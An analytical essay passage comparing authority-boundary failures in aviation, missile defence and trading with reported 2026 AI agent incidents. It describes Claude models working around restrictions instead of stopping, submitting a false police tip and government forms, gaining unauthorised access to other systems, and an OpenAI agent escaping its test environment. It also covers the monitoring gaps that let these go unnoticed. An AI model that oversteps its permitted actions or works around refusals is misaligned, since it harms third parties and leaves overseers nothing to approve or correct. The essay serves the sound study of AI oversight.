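Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. The models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and accessed data they should not have had. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

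Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). In one case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests, and that the White House now requires disclosure.

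An authority boundary depends on the agent accepting a refusal. An agent that tries to get around the refusal may never escalate, leaving its supervisor with no request to approve. The earlier experiments' findings about how carefully people read such requests would then be irrelevant. Rules outside the agent's control can still stop it, but only if whoever wrote them anticipated the workarounds it might try.

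The case that drew the most attention involved a gap in an AI model's instructions. On 18 July, in an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a Philadelphia police form with a message suggesting that it might have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned actions such as logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

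Unlike the Sanremo handbook, the test allowed any action its instructions didn't mention, even though the agent chose its own tasks without a user's request. A short list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have ruled out the police tip form even if nobody had foreseen that the agent might use one.

Nobody was watching the test closely enough to intervene. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police had not known about it. Their website had marked it as spam, so no investigator had spent time on it, but the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

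Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. It also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions, and began changing how it trains its models. The company says new tools blocked every case in the report (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, and the next agent may do something different.

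More serious incidents also took months to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. The fourth, from January, was discovered only after staff identified transcripts in August that the search had missed.

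OpenAI had a comparable failure when an agent in one of its security evaluations broke out of its test environment and breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times. Supervisors of these tests may have expected that nothing an agent did could matter outside them. The engineer shouldn't assume a rehearsal is harmless just because someone has labelled the system a copy.

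### Where each boundary failed

The failures need different remedies, so any company that responds to all of them by adding a human approval step warrants suspicion.

| Case | Who or what could act | Time for a person | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The captain decided | Under 5 minutes | The crew misidentified the aircraft and misread its altitude |
| Patriot | Software classified the target, and the crew could overrule it | Seconds | Classification, with too little time to correct it |
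| Überlingen | A controller and TCAS both gave instructions | 36 seconds after TCAS's instruction | Authority was unclear |
| Knight Capital | Software traded, and staff could shut it down | 89 minutes before trading, then about 45 while it ran | Alerts didn't work as alerts, and no limit stopped the losses |
| False police tip | The model chose and carried out its own task | No deadline, but nobody was watching | The instructions left a gap, and detection took 72 days |
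| Other agent incidents in Anthropic's October report | The model was supposed to stay within restrictions | Often none, because it didn't ask | In most cases the model didn't stop |

More time would probably have helped the Patriot crews and the pilots over Überlingen, but it would not have helped Knight, whose staff already had an hour and a half. Clearer authority would have helped most at Überlingen, whereas Captain Rogers already knew that the decision was his.

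The F-16's system avoids most of these failures because it needs only the aircraft's position and a map, acts without waiting for anyone, and has clear rules for whether it or the pilot has authority. Few of the decisions an engineer makes at night are that simple. Blocking a mass deletion is close, but an engineer may also have to choose which customers a partly working shop should serve.

### Hindsight and missing successes

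Investigators know the outcome, which makes some clues look more obvious than they were at the time. When one officer suggested that Flight 655 might be commercial, the crew may already have heard similar doubts about aircraft that turned out to be military, so the suggestion may have stood out less to them than it does now. Knight's emails also look less damning given how many automated messages its staff received on mornings when nothing went wrong.

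It also matters who investigates. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account of the Vincennes with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the airliner was diving and outside its usual corridor, but Fogarty found it was climbing and inside the corridor. Crowe then reviewed the report that corrected him and concluded that nobody on the ship was culpable. He may well be right, but an outsider's judgement would be more convincing.

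BFU was better placed to investigate Überlingen. German law made prevention the inquiry's only purpose and excluded blame, and representatives of four other countries took part. The October report on Claude is weaker in this respect because Anthropic investigated its own products and, as Rijo points out, nobody independently verified the cases. News coverage can add mistakes. The Straits Times lists the White House among the affected organisations, but Anthropic says only that it briefed the White House.

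Investigators usually choose cases because of the harm, so they see fewer in which the same mistake caused none. A near miss can teach almost the same lesson as a crash, but it's much easier to ignore. In January 2001, a controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions to a Japan Airlines crew, who followed the controller and narrowly missed another plane. About 100 people were injured, but there was still no international rule on which instruction to follow when a similar conflict led to the Überlingen collision 17 months later, killing 71 people.

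Almost none of these reports record how often a boundary held. Suppose a company's agents destroy customer data ten times in a year. If supervisors stopped another 90 attempts, their catch rate was 90 per cent, but if they stopped 9,990, it was 99.9 per cent. The ten accident reports would be the same in either case. Patriot's record has a similar problem. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions in 2003, and most passed its batteries safely. Two fatal mistakes were still too many, but they don't show how well the crews usually judged what they saw.

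For one of the 2026 incidents, the total number of runs is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs (21 per cent) by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. The testers had asked the model to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual safeguards off. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. An agent that runs an online shop should do far better, but this test can't be used to estimate how much better.

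A very large total can also make incidents look rarer than they are. After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, under 2 per cent, for a closer look at possible internet access. Most of the rest probably gave the model no opportunity to cause such an incident, so a rate of four in 481 million would understate the risk in those that did. The October report on less severe cases gives no totals, according to Rijo, so readers can't estimate even a rough rate from it.

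Successes are also easy to overlook when they happen. The spam filter in Philadelphia stopped the false tip on 18 July, but the police learned this only when they searched their records in October.
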